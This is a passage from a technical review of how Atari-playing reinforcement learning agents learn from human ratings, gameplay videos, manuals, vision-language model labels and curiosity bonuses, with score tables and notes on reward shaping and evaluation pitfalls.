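In *GUIDE* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2024), 50 people rated agents continuously by moving a mouse over a scale. The agent added the ratings to the game's reward, and a network trained to imitate each rater took over when the person stopped. One task was a modified Bowling that awarded points for the pins after every roll. All the methods, including one without ratings, did about equally well on it. This is consistent with the ratings in the original game having mainly compensated for its late points. The comparison is confounded, however, because the agent in the modified game also chose the ball's position and curve directly instead of moving a joystick.

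Ratings helped more in two maze games, where the agent earned 10 points for finding a treasure or an opponent and lost 1 point for every step. Ratings raised the success rate by up to 30% over the same learner without them.

Ji and Chen (2025), in *Pref-GUIDE*, reanalysed these ratings and found that the same person often rated nearly identical moments very differently at different times. The drift was less obvious in Bowling than in the mazes. They turn the ratings back into comparisons. Ten consecutive ratings, covering five seconds, yield 45 pairs, and a pair counts as a tie if its ratings differ by less than 5% of the scale. If people rate against a slowly changing standard, comparing ratings within such a short window cancels it out.

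The new reward models trained better agents than GUIDE's in all three tasks when the feedback came from the 15 raters who did best on cognitive tests. With all 50 raters, their agents did slightly worse than GUIDE's in one maze, but not when the 50 models voted on each pair.

### The cost of watching

An hour of live rating covers only an hour of play. Deep TAMER's trainers gave roughly 3,000 to 4,000 ratings an hour, against about 750 an hour for clip comparisons, but they had to watch everything the agent did. At the US minimum wage, watching a whole standard training run would cost about $6,700. Zhang and colleagues paid $20 a session. If a session included all three tasks, with 25 minutes of rating in total, the rate was $48 per hour of rated play, although the fee also covered the cognitive tests. Live rating is therefore affordable only when an agent can learn from minutes of play,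 or when a network can take over the rating from the person.

None of these teams tried Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye or any other game in the sparse and hard group. Rare points alone would not stop Deep TAMER, since a trainer in Montezuma's Revenge could praise the explorer's first step towards the ladder long before it reached the key. The variety of situations would be a greater obstacle, because fifteen minutes of rating, spread evenly over the 24 rooms of the first level, would leave less than 40 seconds for each.

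## Intermediate rewards from videos, written instructions and vision-language models

Live ratings cover little of a large game, so researchers have also looked for intermediate rewards in gameplay videos posted online, written instructions, and vision-language models. In games with sparse scores, these rewards have worked best when the agent could collect each one only once.

### Checkpoints from YouTube videos

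*Playing hard exploration games by watching YouTube* (Aytar, Pfaff and colleagues, 2018) turned YouTube videos into a reward. These videos lack the record of every joystick movement and point that came with DQfD's expert recordings, which were made in the agent's own emulator. Their picture may also differ from the agent's screen in size and colour, or have text and a player's avatar on top.

They first trained a network to turn any picture of the game into a list of numbers, so that the same moment in two videos would get similar numbers. Nobody had marked which moments matched. The network learned from two guessing tasks, using three videos of each game:

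- Given two pictures from the same video, it estimated how far apart they were, choosing among six ranges from 0 frames to 21–200 frames.
- Given a picture and a snippet of sound, it estimated how far apart those were. Atari games play distinctive sounds when the player jumps or picks something up, so this task drew the network's attention to such events.

To check the alignment, the researchers took a frame from one video, found its closest match in another, and then found that match's closest frame in the first video. With the trained network, 44.2% of frames led back to within one frame of the starting point, compared with 30.5% using raw pixels.

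They then placed a checkpoint at every 16th frame of one further video, which is about one a second. The agent's reward was

$$r = \begin{cases} 0.5 & \text{if } z_{\text{agent}} \cdot z_{\text{checkpoint}} > 0.5 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where each $z$ is a picture's list of numbers, centred and scaled to length 1. Only the next two checkpoints counted at any time. The agent therefore had to follow the video roughly in order, and could not collect the same reward twice. Reaching the key in Montezuma's Revenge takes about 100 steps, so an agent that kept pace with the video would pass about six checkpoints on the way.

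The table shows the average score of the best agent over 200 games.

| Player | Montezuma's Revenge | Pitfall! | Private Eye |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average human | 4,743 | 6,464 | 69,571 |
| DQfD, with the true score | 4,660 | 57 | 42,457 |
| Checkpoints only | 37,233 | 54,912 | 98,213 |
| Checkpoints and true score | 58,175 | 76,813 | 98,763 |

Without checkpoints, the same learning algorithm earned no points in Montezuma's Revenge or Pitfall!. With checkpoints but no access to the score, it beat the average human in all three games. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, it also beat the professional tester whose recordings Ibarz and colleagues used. The method needed no labels from annotators, but someone had to find a video of a good player.

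The reward rule also limits what the agent can learn. Rewards stop at the last checkpoint, so an agent trained on checkpoints alone has no reason to explore a room that the video doesn't show. If the agent takes a shortcut that misses two checkpoints in a row, it earns nothing more until it goes back for one of them. Every checkpoint is worth the same, so the rewards don't distinguish the moment when the player takes the key from a moment of walking. The agent can still improve on details. Aytar and colleagues observed it adjusting the timing of its jumps over enemies while keeping to the player's route.

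In Private Eye, the agent came close to the scores in the four videos, which end with between 101,500 and 101,800 points, only 3% to 4% more than it earned from checkpoints alone. Adding the true score to the reward gained it just 550 points, whereas in Montezuma's Revenge it raised the result by 56%. Agents trained on three different videos of Montezuma's Revenge all cleared the first level, but their scores differed.

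### Instructions and manuals

A written instruction is easier to produce than a skilled recording, but a program has to connect its words to the game. In *Using Natural Language for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Goyal, Niekum and Mooney trained a network to make this connection for Montezuma's Revenge. They cut 20 recordings of human play into 2,708 three-second clips and asked online workers what instructions they would give a friend to play the same way. Filtering the responses left 6,870 descriptions, such as "climb down the ladder".

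The network's input is the instruction and the share of time the agent has spent on each of the 18 joystick actions, without the screen image. From this it estimates the probability that the actions match the instruction. For "climb down the ladder", its estimate rose with the share of downward movements and fell with the share of every other common action. This is a crude way to interpret the instruction, but in most places the player can do only one sensible thing with a nearby object.

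The researchers tested the reward on 15 short tasks, each with a fixed starting point and goal. The agent also received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, so the instructions only supplemented that reward. Over 500,000 steps, agents with instructions completed a task 1,529 times on average, compared with 903 times without. That is 69% more, although the paper reports 60%. Instructions sped up learning in 11 tasks, made no clear difference in three, and slowed it in one. The network handled the word "jump" poorly, probably because people use it for jumping on the spot, to the left and to the right, which are separate actions.

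Cao, Ramachandra and Yu (2023), in *Temporal Video-Language Alignment Network for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, extended the method, and their agent completed tasks more often on average, again on 15 tasks from the game. Neither result covers the full game. An earlier paper, *Beating Atari with Natural Language Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2017), began by rewarding the agent for reaching hand-picked locations in the first room, which helped it get farther. Plain A3C still scored 0 there after 200 million frames.

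*Read and Reap the Rewards* (Wu, Fan and colleagues, 2023) uses the manuals that came with the games to give the agent extra rewards. One language model picks out passages that answer questions such as "What is the objective of the game?" A second model reads these passages and answers a yes-or-no question about each important object, such as whether a player who wants to win should hit a ghost. During play, the agent gains 5 points of extra reward whenever it touches an object with a "yes" and loses 5 whenever it touches one with a "no". The Skiing manual states only that a collision wastes time and that the fastest run wins, so the second model has to infer that hitting a tree lowers the score.

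The agents also trained on the true score. In Tennis, Ms. Pac-Man and Breakout, the researchers withheld it until the end of each game to make the rewards sparse.

| Game | A2C | A2C with manual | Agent57 | Agent57 with manual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tennis | −23 | −5 | −23 | 0 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 452 | 580 | 708 | 1,000 |
| Breakout | 2 | 14 | 2 | 38 |

A second set of results in the paper lists a score of −4.5 for A2C with the manual in Breakout, which must be a misprint because Breakout never takes points away. When the score arrived at the usual times, the manual sped up training but did not raise the final score. This fits the idea that intermediate rewards matter most when points are rare. However, delaying the score does not make a game as hard to explore as Montezuma's Revenge, because a random player still breaks bricks in the altered Breakout and only learns about them later.

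The method also needs the positions of objects, which the researchers calculated from the console's memory in these three games. They detected objects from the screen only in Skiing, where the detector sometimes merged the skier with a tree or missed a flag. The Skiing agent still did 60% better than random play.

### When an added reward changes the best policy

Goyal and colleagues did not pay the agent for matching the instruction at each step. They paid it for changes in the match. This is potential-based shaping, the remedy for reward pits, which adds $\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for a move from $s$ to $s'$. In their method, the potential $\Phi$ is the probability that the actions fit the instruction minus the probability that they do not. Over $T$ steps, the discounted extra rewards add up to

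$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

because each potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, except the first and the last. As $T$ grows, the last term shrinks towards zero. What remains depends only on the starting situation, which the agent doesn't choose. Every policy's total therefore changes by the same amount, and the policy that was best before is still the best. If an episode can end, the potential of its final situation has to be zero, or the agent will gain by ending in one place and not another.

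Suppose the potential is 5 beside the key in Montezuma's Revenge and 0 everywhere else, with a discount factor of 0.99. An agent that arrives beside the key earns $0.99 \times 5 = 4.95$, then loses 0.05 for each further step it stays there. If it waits forever, those losses total 4.95 when discounted to the moment of arrival, which cancels the reward for arriving. A plain bonus of 0.05 for every step beside the key would make the same wait worth 5.

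Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved the general result in 1999. It requires a potential that depends only on the current situation. Goyal and colleagues' potential depends on everything the agent has done so far, so they treated the tally of past actions as part of the situation.

The guarantee does not cover how fast the agent learns. A misleading potential can misdirect the agent for a long time, as the instructions with "jump" did. The guarantee also assumes that the agent has some other reward. If the score is hidden and the shaping term is the only reward, every policy earns the same total, so none is best. A method that replaces the score therefore has to change which policy is best, and its designers have to make sure that the new best policy is a good one.

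Aytar and colleagues' checkpoints make following the video the best policy, and since each reward is available only once, the agent cannot gain by going back and forth. The rewards from manuals have no such limit. In Breakout, only contact between the ball and the paddle counts, so the extra reward encourages keeping the ball in play, as the contractors in the 2018 experiment did. This usually leads to points as well. In Tennis, it may not lead to points, because an agent that returned every ball and never finished a rally would collect 5 points of extra reward per stroke and end with a score of 0, which is the best result in the table.

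### Scoring a screen against a description

A vision-language model takes both pictures and text as input. Researchers use such models to produce rewards, either by scoring how well a screen fits a description or by labeling pairs of clips as an annotator would.

Scoring usually relies on CLIP, a model trained on pictures with captions. One part of it turns a description $l$ into a list of numbers $F_L(l)$, and another turns a picture $o$ into a list of the same length, $F_I(o)$. The reward is the cosine similarity between the two lists:

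$$r = \frac{F_L(l)\cdot F_I(o)}{\lVert F_L(l)\rVert\,\lVert F_I(o)\rVert}$$

This gives the agent a number at every step, even when the game rarely awards points. But the number is often inaccurate. *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* (2025) notes that its accuracy depends heavily on the wording of the description and on how closely the pictures resemble the model's training data. In *Preference VLM*, Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues (2025) plotted the number for an expert robot opening a door and found that it tracked the robot's progress poorly.

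In *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested this kind of reward on Montezuma's Revenge. They wrote a walkthrough as a series of instructions, fine-tuned the models on expert play, and supplemented the game's own reward with the similarity. The score in the table measures how consistently an agent completed subtasks, not game points.

| Rewards added to the game's own | Score |
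|---|---|
| None | 0.151 |
| Similarity, judged from the current screen | 0.142 |
| Similarity, judged from changes during play | 0.150 |
| Novelty | 0.174 |
| Corrected similarity, current screen | 0.162 |
| Corrected similarity, current screen, and novelty | 0.267 |

The uncorrected rewards did not help, and a bonus for unfamiliar situations worked better. A map showed that agents had earned rewards across much of the room, including some for falling off a ledge. The models also gave high scores to recordings played backwards, to instructions with "do not" added in front, and to play that completed only the first half of an instruction. Agents learned the easy part of a movement, such as going in the right direction, but left out the well-timed jump.

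The researchers compared two kinds of error using artificial reward signals. Some signals left out a share of the correct rewards, while others gave small one-off rewards in the wrong places. The misplaced rewards did more harm than the missing ones. This makes sense in a sparse game, because an agent that misses a reward is no worse off than before, but a false reward may be the only one it ever finds.

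Their correction makes rewards rarer. The agent earns a reward for an instruction only once, and only if the similarity $p$ passes a high threshold $\hat q$:

$$r = \max\big(\mathbf{1}[p \ge \hat q] - p(l),\ 0\big)$$

Here $\mathbf{1}[p \ge \hat q]$ is 1 if the similarity reaches the threshold $\hat q$ and 0 otherwise, and $p(l)$ is the share of steps in the previous round of training that reached it for the same instruction. If a model matched "climb the ladder" to 60% of the agent's steps in that round, a new match earns only 0.4. The corrected reward brought a small gain by itself and a large one when combined with novelty, and the agent took the first key more often. Huang and colleagues suggest that the few reliable rewards guide the agent while novelty keeps it exploring between them.

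### Labelling pairs in place of a person

Newer vision-language models can answer questions about pictures, so they can do the annotator's job. The program shows the model two screens, describes the goal and asks which screen is closer to it. A reward model then trains on the answers with the usual Bradley–Terry formula.

*VLM-AR3L* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how often several models answered correctly in ten tasks. The best, Gemini 2.0 Flash, was right on 70% to 91% of pairs across tasks, while CLIP was right on 7% to 67%. The researchers showed the models single screens because they considered models less reliable with several pictures or video. Seeing only single screens would be a handicap in Breakout and other Atari games where motion matters.

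They trained two reward models on the answers. One scores a single screen, and the other compares the current screen with an earlier one and outputs 1 for progress, −1 for a setback and 0 for uncertain cases. Six of the tasks were simulated control and robot problems, and every agent trained this way succeeded at them. The other four were in Minecraft, where the researchers could compare the result with hand-written rewards. The table shows success rates.

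| Minecraft task | Sparse hand-written reward | Dense hand-written reward | Model's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fight a spider | 84% | 99% | 85% |
| Milk a cow | 37% | 38% | 95% |
| Shear a sheep | 47% | 67% | 70% |
| Hunt a cow | 15% | 58% | 52% |

With three runs per task and five test games per run, small differences mean little. But in two of the tasks, milking and hunting a cow, the labels worked far better than the sparse reward. The reward for progress resembles potential-based shaping, except that rounding it to 1, 0 or −1 means that rewards for advancing and penalties for going back no longer always cancel. In principle, an agent could collect reward repeatedly by advancing in one large step, drifting back too slowly for the model to detect, and advancing again.

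In sparse games, such a labeller would see many pairs of clips in which nothing notable happens. Luu, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models*, point out that a model will often invent a preference between two equally bad clips. If points came once a minute and the model invented a preference for one in ten of the pairs without points, 6,800 labels would include about 640 invented preferences and about 370 labels that involve points. Not all of the 640 would be harmful, because a model with knowledge of the key might correctly prefer the clip in which the explorer is nearer to it.

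Luu and colleagues avoided the problem by asking for a rating of each clip, from "very bad" to "very good". But early in training nearly every rating is "bad", so the reward model learns to predict "bad" for everything. To counter this, they drew every training batch from all the rating classes and gave rare classes more weight. Their agents learned robot control and household navigation tasks.

Ghosh and colleagues combined automatic labels with human ones. They labelled pairs by CLIP-style similarity and compared each label with the reward model's prediction. They kept the label if the two agreed and reversed it if they disagreed strongly. People judged a sample of the pairs that fell between these cases. On five robot tasks, this method needed up to half as many human labels as earlier methods.

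A reward based on a rare event is sparse whether a person or a model labels the event. In *Training a Conditioned Video Game Agent on a VLM Annotated Dataset* (2026), Schmid and Frosio had a vision-language model answer three questions about a racing game every 0.3 seconds, then trained an agent to predict the answers. The agent recognised 99% of the moments when the car was moving forward, but only 8% to 23% of those when it was hitting a barrier. Collisions took up about a tenth of the time, and may also have been too short for labels 0.3 seconds apart. Schmid and Frosio conclude that a denser reward requires a different question, such as whether the car is in the middle of the road. In *VLMs for Videogame Data Annotation* (2026), they also found that asking several questions in one prompt generally made the answers less accurate.

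Models can also label failures as successes. In *VLAW* (2026), a model that judged whether a robot had succeeded did this too often when it answered yes or no. The researchers reduced these false positives by accepting a success only if the model gave "yes" a probability above 80%.

None of these experiments used an Atari game, but their error rates suggest caution. On most tasks, Gemini 2.0 Flash made more mistakes than the human contractors, whose error rate was already high enough to clearly harm results in Montezuma's Revenge.

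### AtariBench

Newer vision-language models make fewer mistakes, and *AtariBench* (Fu, Huo and colleagues, 2026) tests how well they follow Atari games by having them play 20 of them. A model receives the rules, the current screen and some earlier moments of play, along with short messages about points and lost lives. It then chooses the next one to ten actions. The game pauses while the model is thinking, so a slow answer doesn't affect play. Each model played every game ten times for 30 seconds.

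Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 had the best average ranks among the vision-language models, though Gemini 3.1 Pro scored only about 4.5 points per run in Breakout. For 16 of the games, the researchers could also test agents that others had trained by reinforcement learning on that one game. These agents ranked first in 14 of the 16 games.

Rankings in AtariBench are only indirect evidence of a model's value as an annotator, because playing and judging are different abilities. A Breakout player has to predict where the ball will land and get the paddle there in time, and one mistake can spoil the rest of the game. An annotator only has to see whether the paddle met the ball in a finished clip, and a mistake spoils one label. Even the agents that ranked first in 14 games cannot compare two clips or answer a question about them.

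Fu and colleagues also asked models multiple-choice questions, which are closer to an annotator's work. The questions cover ten games and test whether a model can identify what is on the screen, tell how it is moving, and pick the next action.

| Model | Perception | Motion | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, high effort | 65% | 72% | 67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low effort | 100% | 69% | 82% |
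| GPT-5.4, low effort | 91% | 74% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high effort | 88% | 93% | 98% |

The researchers used GPT-5.6 Sol, which did not play, to look for mistakes in the other models' play, and it found them in 106 of 300 turns. This comes close to machine feedback on Atari, but nobody trained an agent on its judgments, and it could read the messages about points and lives. Its overall error rate on the questions was 7%, similar to the contractors' error rate on pairs of clips, though the questions had clearer answers.

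Earlier images sometimes confused the models playing the games. Researchers took 28 cases in which a model had misjudged an object's position and asked it again. It was wrong in 39% of cases when it saw the full history and in 11% when it saw only the current screen. An annotator that compares two clips has to keep many more images separate.

The choice of games also favours dense scores. Fu and colleagues left out games with sparse feedback that a person could not learn from a 30-second clip, and they classify 17 of the 20 games they kept as dense. Freeway is the only one from the group classed as sparse and hard in 2016. Anyone testing a vision-language model as an annotator would have to black out the score, because the model could otherwise pick the clip with the higher score just by reading the numbers.

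Machine labels are not necessarily cheaper than human ones. Running Gemini 3.1 Pro on the whole benchmark cost about $522 for 27,938 requests, or just under 2 cents each. If a comparison of two clips cost the same, 6,800 comparisons would cost about $127, roughly twice the cost of nine hours of human work at the US minimum wage. However, the model would label clips at any hour of the training run, which the contractors did not.

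## What curiosity achieves with the score and without it

An agent cannot learn that a key is worth taking if it never reaches the key. Curiosity, an extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations, helps an agent see more of a game but contains no information about what people want the agent to do. Curiosity is therefore a useful control for the feedback experiments. Training agents on both the true score and curiosity shows how much of a failure comes from poor exploration, while training them on curiosity alone shows how many points they can earn without any feedback.

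### Bonuses for unfamiliar screens

The oldest form of curiosity is a count. The agent keeps a tally of how often it has been in each situation and earns a bonus that shrinks as the tally grows. On Atari a plain tally is useless, because the same screen hardly ever appears twice and nearly every count would be zero. Bellemare and colleagues therefore estimated the count from a density model, a program that gives each screen $x$ a probability $\rho$ based on the screens seen so far. After training on $x$ once more, the model gives it a slightly higher probability $\rho'$. If the model behaved like a tally with $N$ sightings of $x$ among $n$ screens, then

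$$\rho = \frac{N}{n}, \qquad \rho' = \frac{N+1}{n+1}, \qquad\text{and so}\qquad N = \frac{\rho\,(1-\rho')}{\rho'-\rho}$$

Suppose one more sighting raises the probability from 0.0010 to 0.0012. The estimated count is then about 5, even if the agent has seen only similar screens and never this exact one. The bonus is

$$\frac{0.05}{\sqrt{N+0.01}}$$

which comes to 0.5 for an entirely new screen, 0.022 after five sightings and 0.0005 after 10,000.

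In Montezuma's Revenge, a DQN agent with this bonus had seen 15 of the first level's 24 rooms after 50 million frames, while an agent without it had seen two. The agent with the bonus scored an average of 2,461 at that point and 3,439 after 100 million frames. These results also depended on a change the researchers had made to DQN, which let it learn partly from the rewards that actually followed each action. Without that change, an agent with the bonus still explored more than an agent without it, but its play soon deteriorated.

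They also added the bonus to A3C. In Enduro, this raised the score from 0 to 749, a result that bears directly on the 2017 feedback experiment. Switching A2C to generalised advantage estimation had a similar effect, so either better exploration or better credit for past actions was enough to get the car moving without human feedback. In H.E.R.O., however, the bonus cut A3C's score from 32,613 to 15,077.

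Random network distillation replaces counting with prediction. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, used one network $f$ with random weights that never change, and trained a second network $\hat f$ to reproduce its outputs on the screens the agent sees. The bonus is the remaining error:

$$\lVert \hat f(o) - f(o)\rVert^2$$

The error is small on familiar kinds of screen and large on new ones. In Montezuma's Revenge, PPO averaged 8,152 points with this bonus and 2,497 without it, after nearly 2 billion frames. The best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms but rarely finished the level. The level has four keys and six doors, each key works once, and the last room lies behind two doors. The player therefore has to walk past easier doors that would earn points immediately, and the bonus was too small to outweigh those points.

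An older method, which rewards the agent for failing to predict what happens next, did much worse in the same game. Its agent ended up moving back and forth between two rooms. Sticky actions made it impossible to predict whether the next step would take it across the boundary, so it kept earning the reward. The result resembles the reward pits of the 2018 experiment, although no annotator was involved.

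### Go-Explore and Agent57

Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020), in *First return, then explore*, blame two habits for the limits of such agents. They lose track of promising places once the bonus there has worn off, and their exploratory moves on the way back often kill them before they arrive. Go-Explore avoids both by keeping an archive:

1. It shrinks each screen to a coarse picture, so that similar screens count as one place, and saves the state of the emulator the first time it reaches each place.
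2. It picks a place from the archive, favouring promising ones, and restores the saved state.
3. It plays random actions from there and adds any new places to the archive. If it reaches a known place with a higher score or by a shorter route, it keeps the better route.
4. At the end it trains a policy to imitate the best routes, with sticky actions switched on so that the policy cannot simply memorise them.

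The trained policies averaged 43,791 points in Montezuma's Revenge. When the archive recorded the explorer's room, position, level and keys instead of a coarse image, the average rose to 1.7 million, above the human record of 1.2 million. Random actions were enough for exploration, which suggests that the hard part of a game with sparse rewards is getting back to the edge of what has been explored. But few tasks outside simulators let anyone save a state and return to it later.

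*Agent57* does not use saved states. It trains one network to represent a range of policies, from very exploratory to purely greedy, and learns during training which to favour. It was the first deep reinforcement learning agent to beat the standard human score in all 57 games of the usual set, although Ecoffet and colleagues object that the tests were mostly deterministic. It also needed a huge amount of play. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) lists Agent57's Q\*bert score as 3,807 after 1 billion frames and 437,607 after 90 billion. The paper's own agent, MEME, reached 96,190 after 200 million frames.

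### Gains that did not carry over

Most of this work demonstrated its results on Montezuma's Revenge. In *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment*, Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2021) tested whether the bonuses help in other games. They added each bonus to the same agent, Rainbow, and trained each version for 200 million frames with sticky actions.

The bonuses worked in Montezuma's Revenge, where random network distillation and two versions of the count each averaged close to 5,000 points. Random network distillation therefore had no advantage over the older count-based method. In the other six sparse games, the researchers saw no difference between the bonuses and plain ε-greedy exploration, except in Gravitar, where ε-greedy did better. Their table shows at least one temporary exception, in Private Eye, where a prediction-based bonus had averaged 12,156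 points after 50 million frames and ε-greedy 128. Over the full set of 60 games, the bonuses lowered scores about as often as they raised them. Neither tuning them on easier games nor training for a billion frames changed this.

This seems to contradict Burda and colleagues, whose bonus raised PPO's score in Venture from 0 to 1,859. The difference may come from the learning algorithms. Rainbow replays surprising moments more often than ordinary ones, so it can learn from a single lucky success many times, while PPO discards its experience after each update. Ali Taïga and colleagues suggest that Rainbow's replay makes a bonus redundant. If they are right, a bonus helps most when the learning algorithm is weak, as the human labels did in Enduro.

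### The sparse games in 2026

*Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, October 2026) introduced Wayfarer, an agent that explores with skills it discovers itself, called options. The agent can choose an option as it would choose a joystick movement, and the option then controls the joystick for five steps on average.

To find useful skills, Wayfarer learns functions $u$ of the screen that change slowly as it plays. In a maze, such a function might distinguish one side of a doorway from the other. Each function yields two skills, one rewarded for raising $u$ and the other for lowering it:

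$$r = \pm\,\big[u(\text{later screen}) - u(\text{current screen})\big]$$

As with potential-based shaping, the rewards for leaving a state and returning to it sum to zero before discounting. A network trained to infer which action the agent took processes the screens, so that the functions track what the agent controls. Without this step, one function in Freeway tracked the two slowest cars, which the agent's chicken cannot influence.

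The score trains only the network that chooses among 18 joystick actions and ten skills, and the agent learns the skills themselves without it. In Private Eye, reaching the detective's gun takes about 600 correct decisions in a row, and a single skill was reaching it after 6% of the training.

The table shows average scores in the seven sparse games of the 2016 classification. The PPO figures come from Burda and colleagues, the Go-Explore figures from Ecoffet and colleagues, and the last two columns from Lintunen and Machado. DreamerV3 learns partly from imagined play. Both DreamerV3 and Wayfarer trained for 200 million frames, a tenth as many as the PPO agents.

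| Game | Average human | PPO | PPO with novelty bonus | Go-Explore | DreamerV3 | Wayfarer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 30 | – | – | 34 | 33 | 34 |
| Gravitar | 3,351 | 3,426 | 3,906 | 7,588 | – | – |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 4,753 | 2,497 | 8,152 | 43,791 | 1,829 | 4,187 |
| Pitfall! | 6,464 | 0 | −3 | 6,954 | −0.1 | −3 |
| Private Eye | 69,571 | 105 | 8,666 | 95,756 | 26,287 | 34,418 |
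| Solaris | 12,327 | 3,387 | 3,282 | 19,671 | 5,829 | 1,935 |
| Venture | 1,188 | 0 | 1,859 | 2,281 | 0 | 1,619 |

Agents can beat the average human in all seven games if they have saved states or about as much play as Agent57 had. With 200 million frames and no saved states, they still fall well short in Pitfall!, Private Eye and Solaris. Lintunen and Machado know of no agent that has scored above zero in Pitfall! after training on a single stream of play. Wayfarer discovered skills there for crossing a deadly pool, jumping over holes and travelling underground, but it still ended just below zero. Being able to move around the game was not enough for it to learn to collect treasure.

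### Never finding the points, or never learning what they are for

An agent that trains on feedback and scores zero in Montezuma's Revenge may never have reached the key, or may have reached it without learning that it matters. To tell which happened, researchers need to train a second agent on the true score, with the same learning algorithm, exploration and amount of play. If that agent also fails, the first agent's failure is not evidence against the feedback.

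By this test, several of the failures on sparse games are uninformative. Ibarz and colleagues' agents made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge on comparisons alone, but plain DQN earned almost nothing even with the true score. With an expert's recordings, their agent could reach the key, so the 1,640-point gap between the learned reward and the true score is a fairer measure of what the feedback failed to teach.

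T-REX's score of zero is harder to interpret. A PPO agent trained on the true score reached about 2,500 in this game, but it had 40 times as many frames as T-REX's agent. A different learner would allow a fair test without the extra frames. In Ali Taïga and colleagues' experiments, Rainbow with a novelty bonus passed 2,500 points within 50 million frames, the same number T-REX's agent had. If that learner scored zero when trained on T-REX's reward model, poor exploration would be a much less likely explanation.

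The two explanations do not cover every case. Random play occasionally reaches the first key, and Burda and colleagues conclude that poor exploration was not necessarily why the early agents failed. Over 50 million steps, a random player would take the key about 100 times. An agent trained on the true score would be rewarded each time. An annotator would probably see none of these moments in the clips, even though the agent had found the points and the annotator would have recognised them.

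A novelty bonus might also help here if researchers used it to choose which clips to label. In one game that Burda and colleagues recorded, the bonus jumped when the explorer lost a life, narrowly escaped an enemy, got past an obstacle or picked up an object. An annotator would want to see these moments. The most novel clips would include far more keys than random clips, but also a great many deaths.

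Some experiments have partly combined strong exploration with a learned reward. Huang and colleagues combined novelty with language-based rewards in Montezuma's Revenge, but their agent also received the game's own reward. Zhao and colleagues added novelty to a reward learned from recordings, but in some of their games, seeking novelty earns points by itself. A clean test would compare three agents with the same exploration bonus: one that also gets a reward learned from feedback but not the score, one that also gets the true score, and one that gets only the bonus.

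### Playing with no score at all

Agents trained only on a curiosity bonus do surprisingly well. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda and colleagues trained PPO agents on 48 Atari games with no score and no signal that a game had ended. The only reward was the error in predicting the features that a network extracted from the next screen. The agents outscored random play in 70% of the games when the features came from a random network, and in 75% when the network had learned to identify the agent's actions. Predicting raw pixels worked badly in every game they tried it on.

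Beating random play is a weak test, but in some games curious agents scored nearly as high as agents trained on the score. The researchers point to Breakout, where the pattern of bricks becomes more complicated and harder to predict as the ball removes more of them, so a curious agent keeps hitting bricks. When the agent runs out of lives, the wall returns to a uniform pattern that it has seen many times and can easily predict, which gives it a reason to stay alive.

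Curiosity failed in games where seeking novelty did not also earn points. In Atlantis and Ice Hockey, curious agents could do worse than random play. In Pong, games grew longer while the score levelled off, because the agent was prolonging rallies rather than trying to win them. When curious agents controlled both paddles, the rallies lasted so long that the emulator broke down and began cycling through background colours.

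Curiosity alone can earn points even in a game with a sparse score. Burda and colleagues also ran their random-network bonus in Montezuma's Revenge without the score, and the agents consistently found more than half of the rooms. In four of five runs with the best settings, the best return was 6,700 points. The agents earned points because reaching new rooms requires taking keys and opening doors, and both add to the score. They did not score this highly all the time, because they had no reason to keep collecting an object once it had become familiar.

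These results depend considerably on how the program treats the end of a game. The curiosity study hid game ends so that agents could not earn reward just by surviving. The agents still avoided dying, because a new game begins with the most familiar screens.

A visible game end can also hurt exploration. If all future reward stops when the game ends, an agent that tries a dangerous jump towards an unseen room risks losing the reward for anything it might discover later, so it becomes too cautious. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agents without a score explored more when their curiosity reward carried over from one game to the next. Bellemare and colleagues saw a similar effect in agents that were also trained on the score. A3C with the count-based bonus averaged 1,127 points when only the end of the whole game counted as an ending, and 142 when every lost life did.

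### Why a high score may prove little

These results support an objection to nearly every experiment that judges a learned reward by the agent's true score:

1. Researchers hide the score, train an agent on a learned reward, and take a high true score as evidence that the reward captured the aim of the game.
2. In some games, an agent can score highly by seeking novelty or by staying alive, without any information about the aim.
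3. A learned reward can favour novelty or survival by accident. Its output may be slightly positive on every screen, for example, or too high on screens unlike those in the labelled clips.
4. In those games, therefore, a high score need not show that the agent learned what the annotator wanted.

The second premise has good support. The table lists scores for agents in the D-REX paper that were rewarded only for surviving. It also lists scores for agents that learned from comparisons alone, with the largest label budgets in the 2017 and 2018 experiments.

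| Game | Reward of 1 per step | Comparisons, 2017 | Comparisons, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 5,584 | 10,000 | 3,000 |
| Breakout | 69 | 20 | 100 |
| Enduro | 0 | 0 | 1,600 |
| Pong | −5 | 20 | 19 |
| Q\*bert | 17,074 | 13,000 | 5,800 |
| Seaquest | 1 | 1,200 | 1,000 |

The learning algorithms differ, so small gaps in score mean nothing. But in Q\*bert an agent trained only to stay alive beat both agents trained on thousands of comparisons, and in Breakout and Beam Rider it beat one of them. In Enduro, Pong and Seaquest, staying alive did almost nothing for the score.

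The third premise is the weakest because it describes a possibility rather than an observed result. Labels from an oracle that compares points don't favor novelty, so a reward model trained on them would reward novelty only through errors, which new labels keep correcting. The premise is more plausible for a frozen reward model, or for T-REX and D-REX, which give the agent a small reward for every step.

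How much a high score is worth as evidence depends on a ratio:

$$\frac{P(\text{high score} \mid \text{the reward captures the aim})}{P(\text{high score} \mid \text{it does not})}$$

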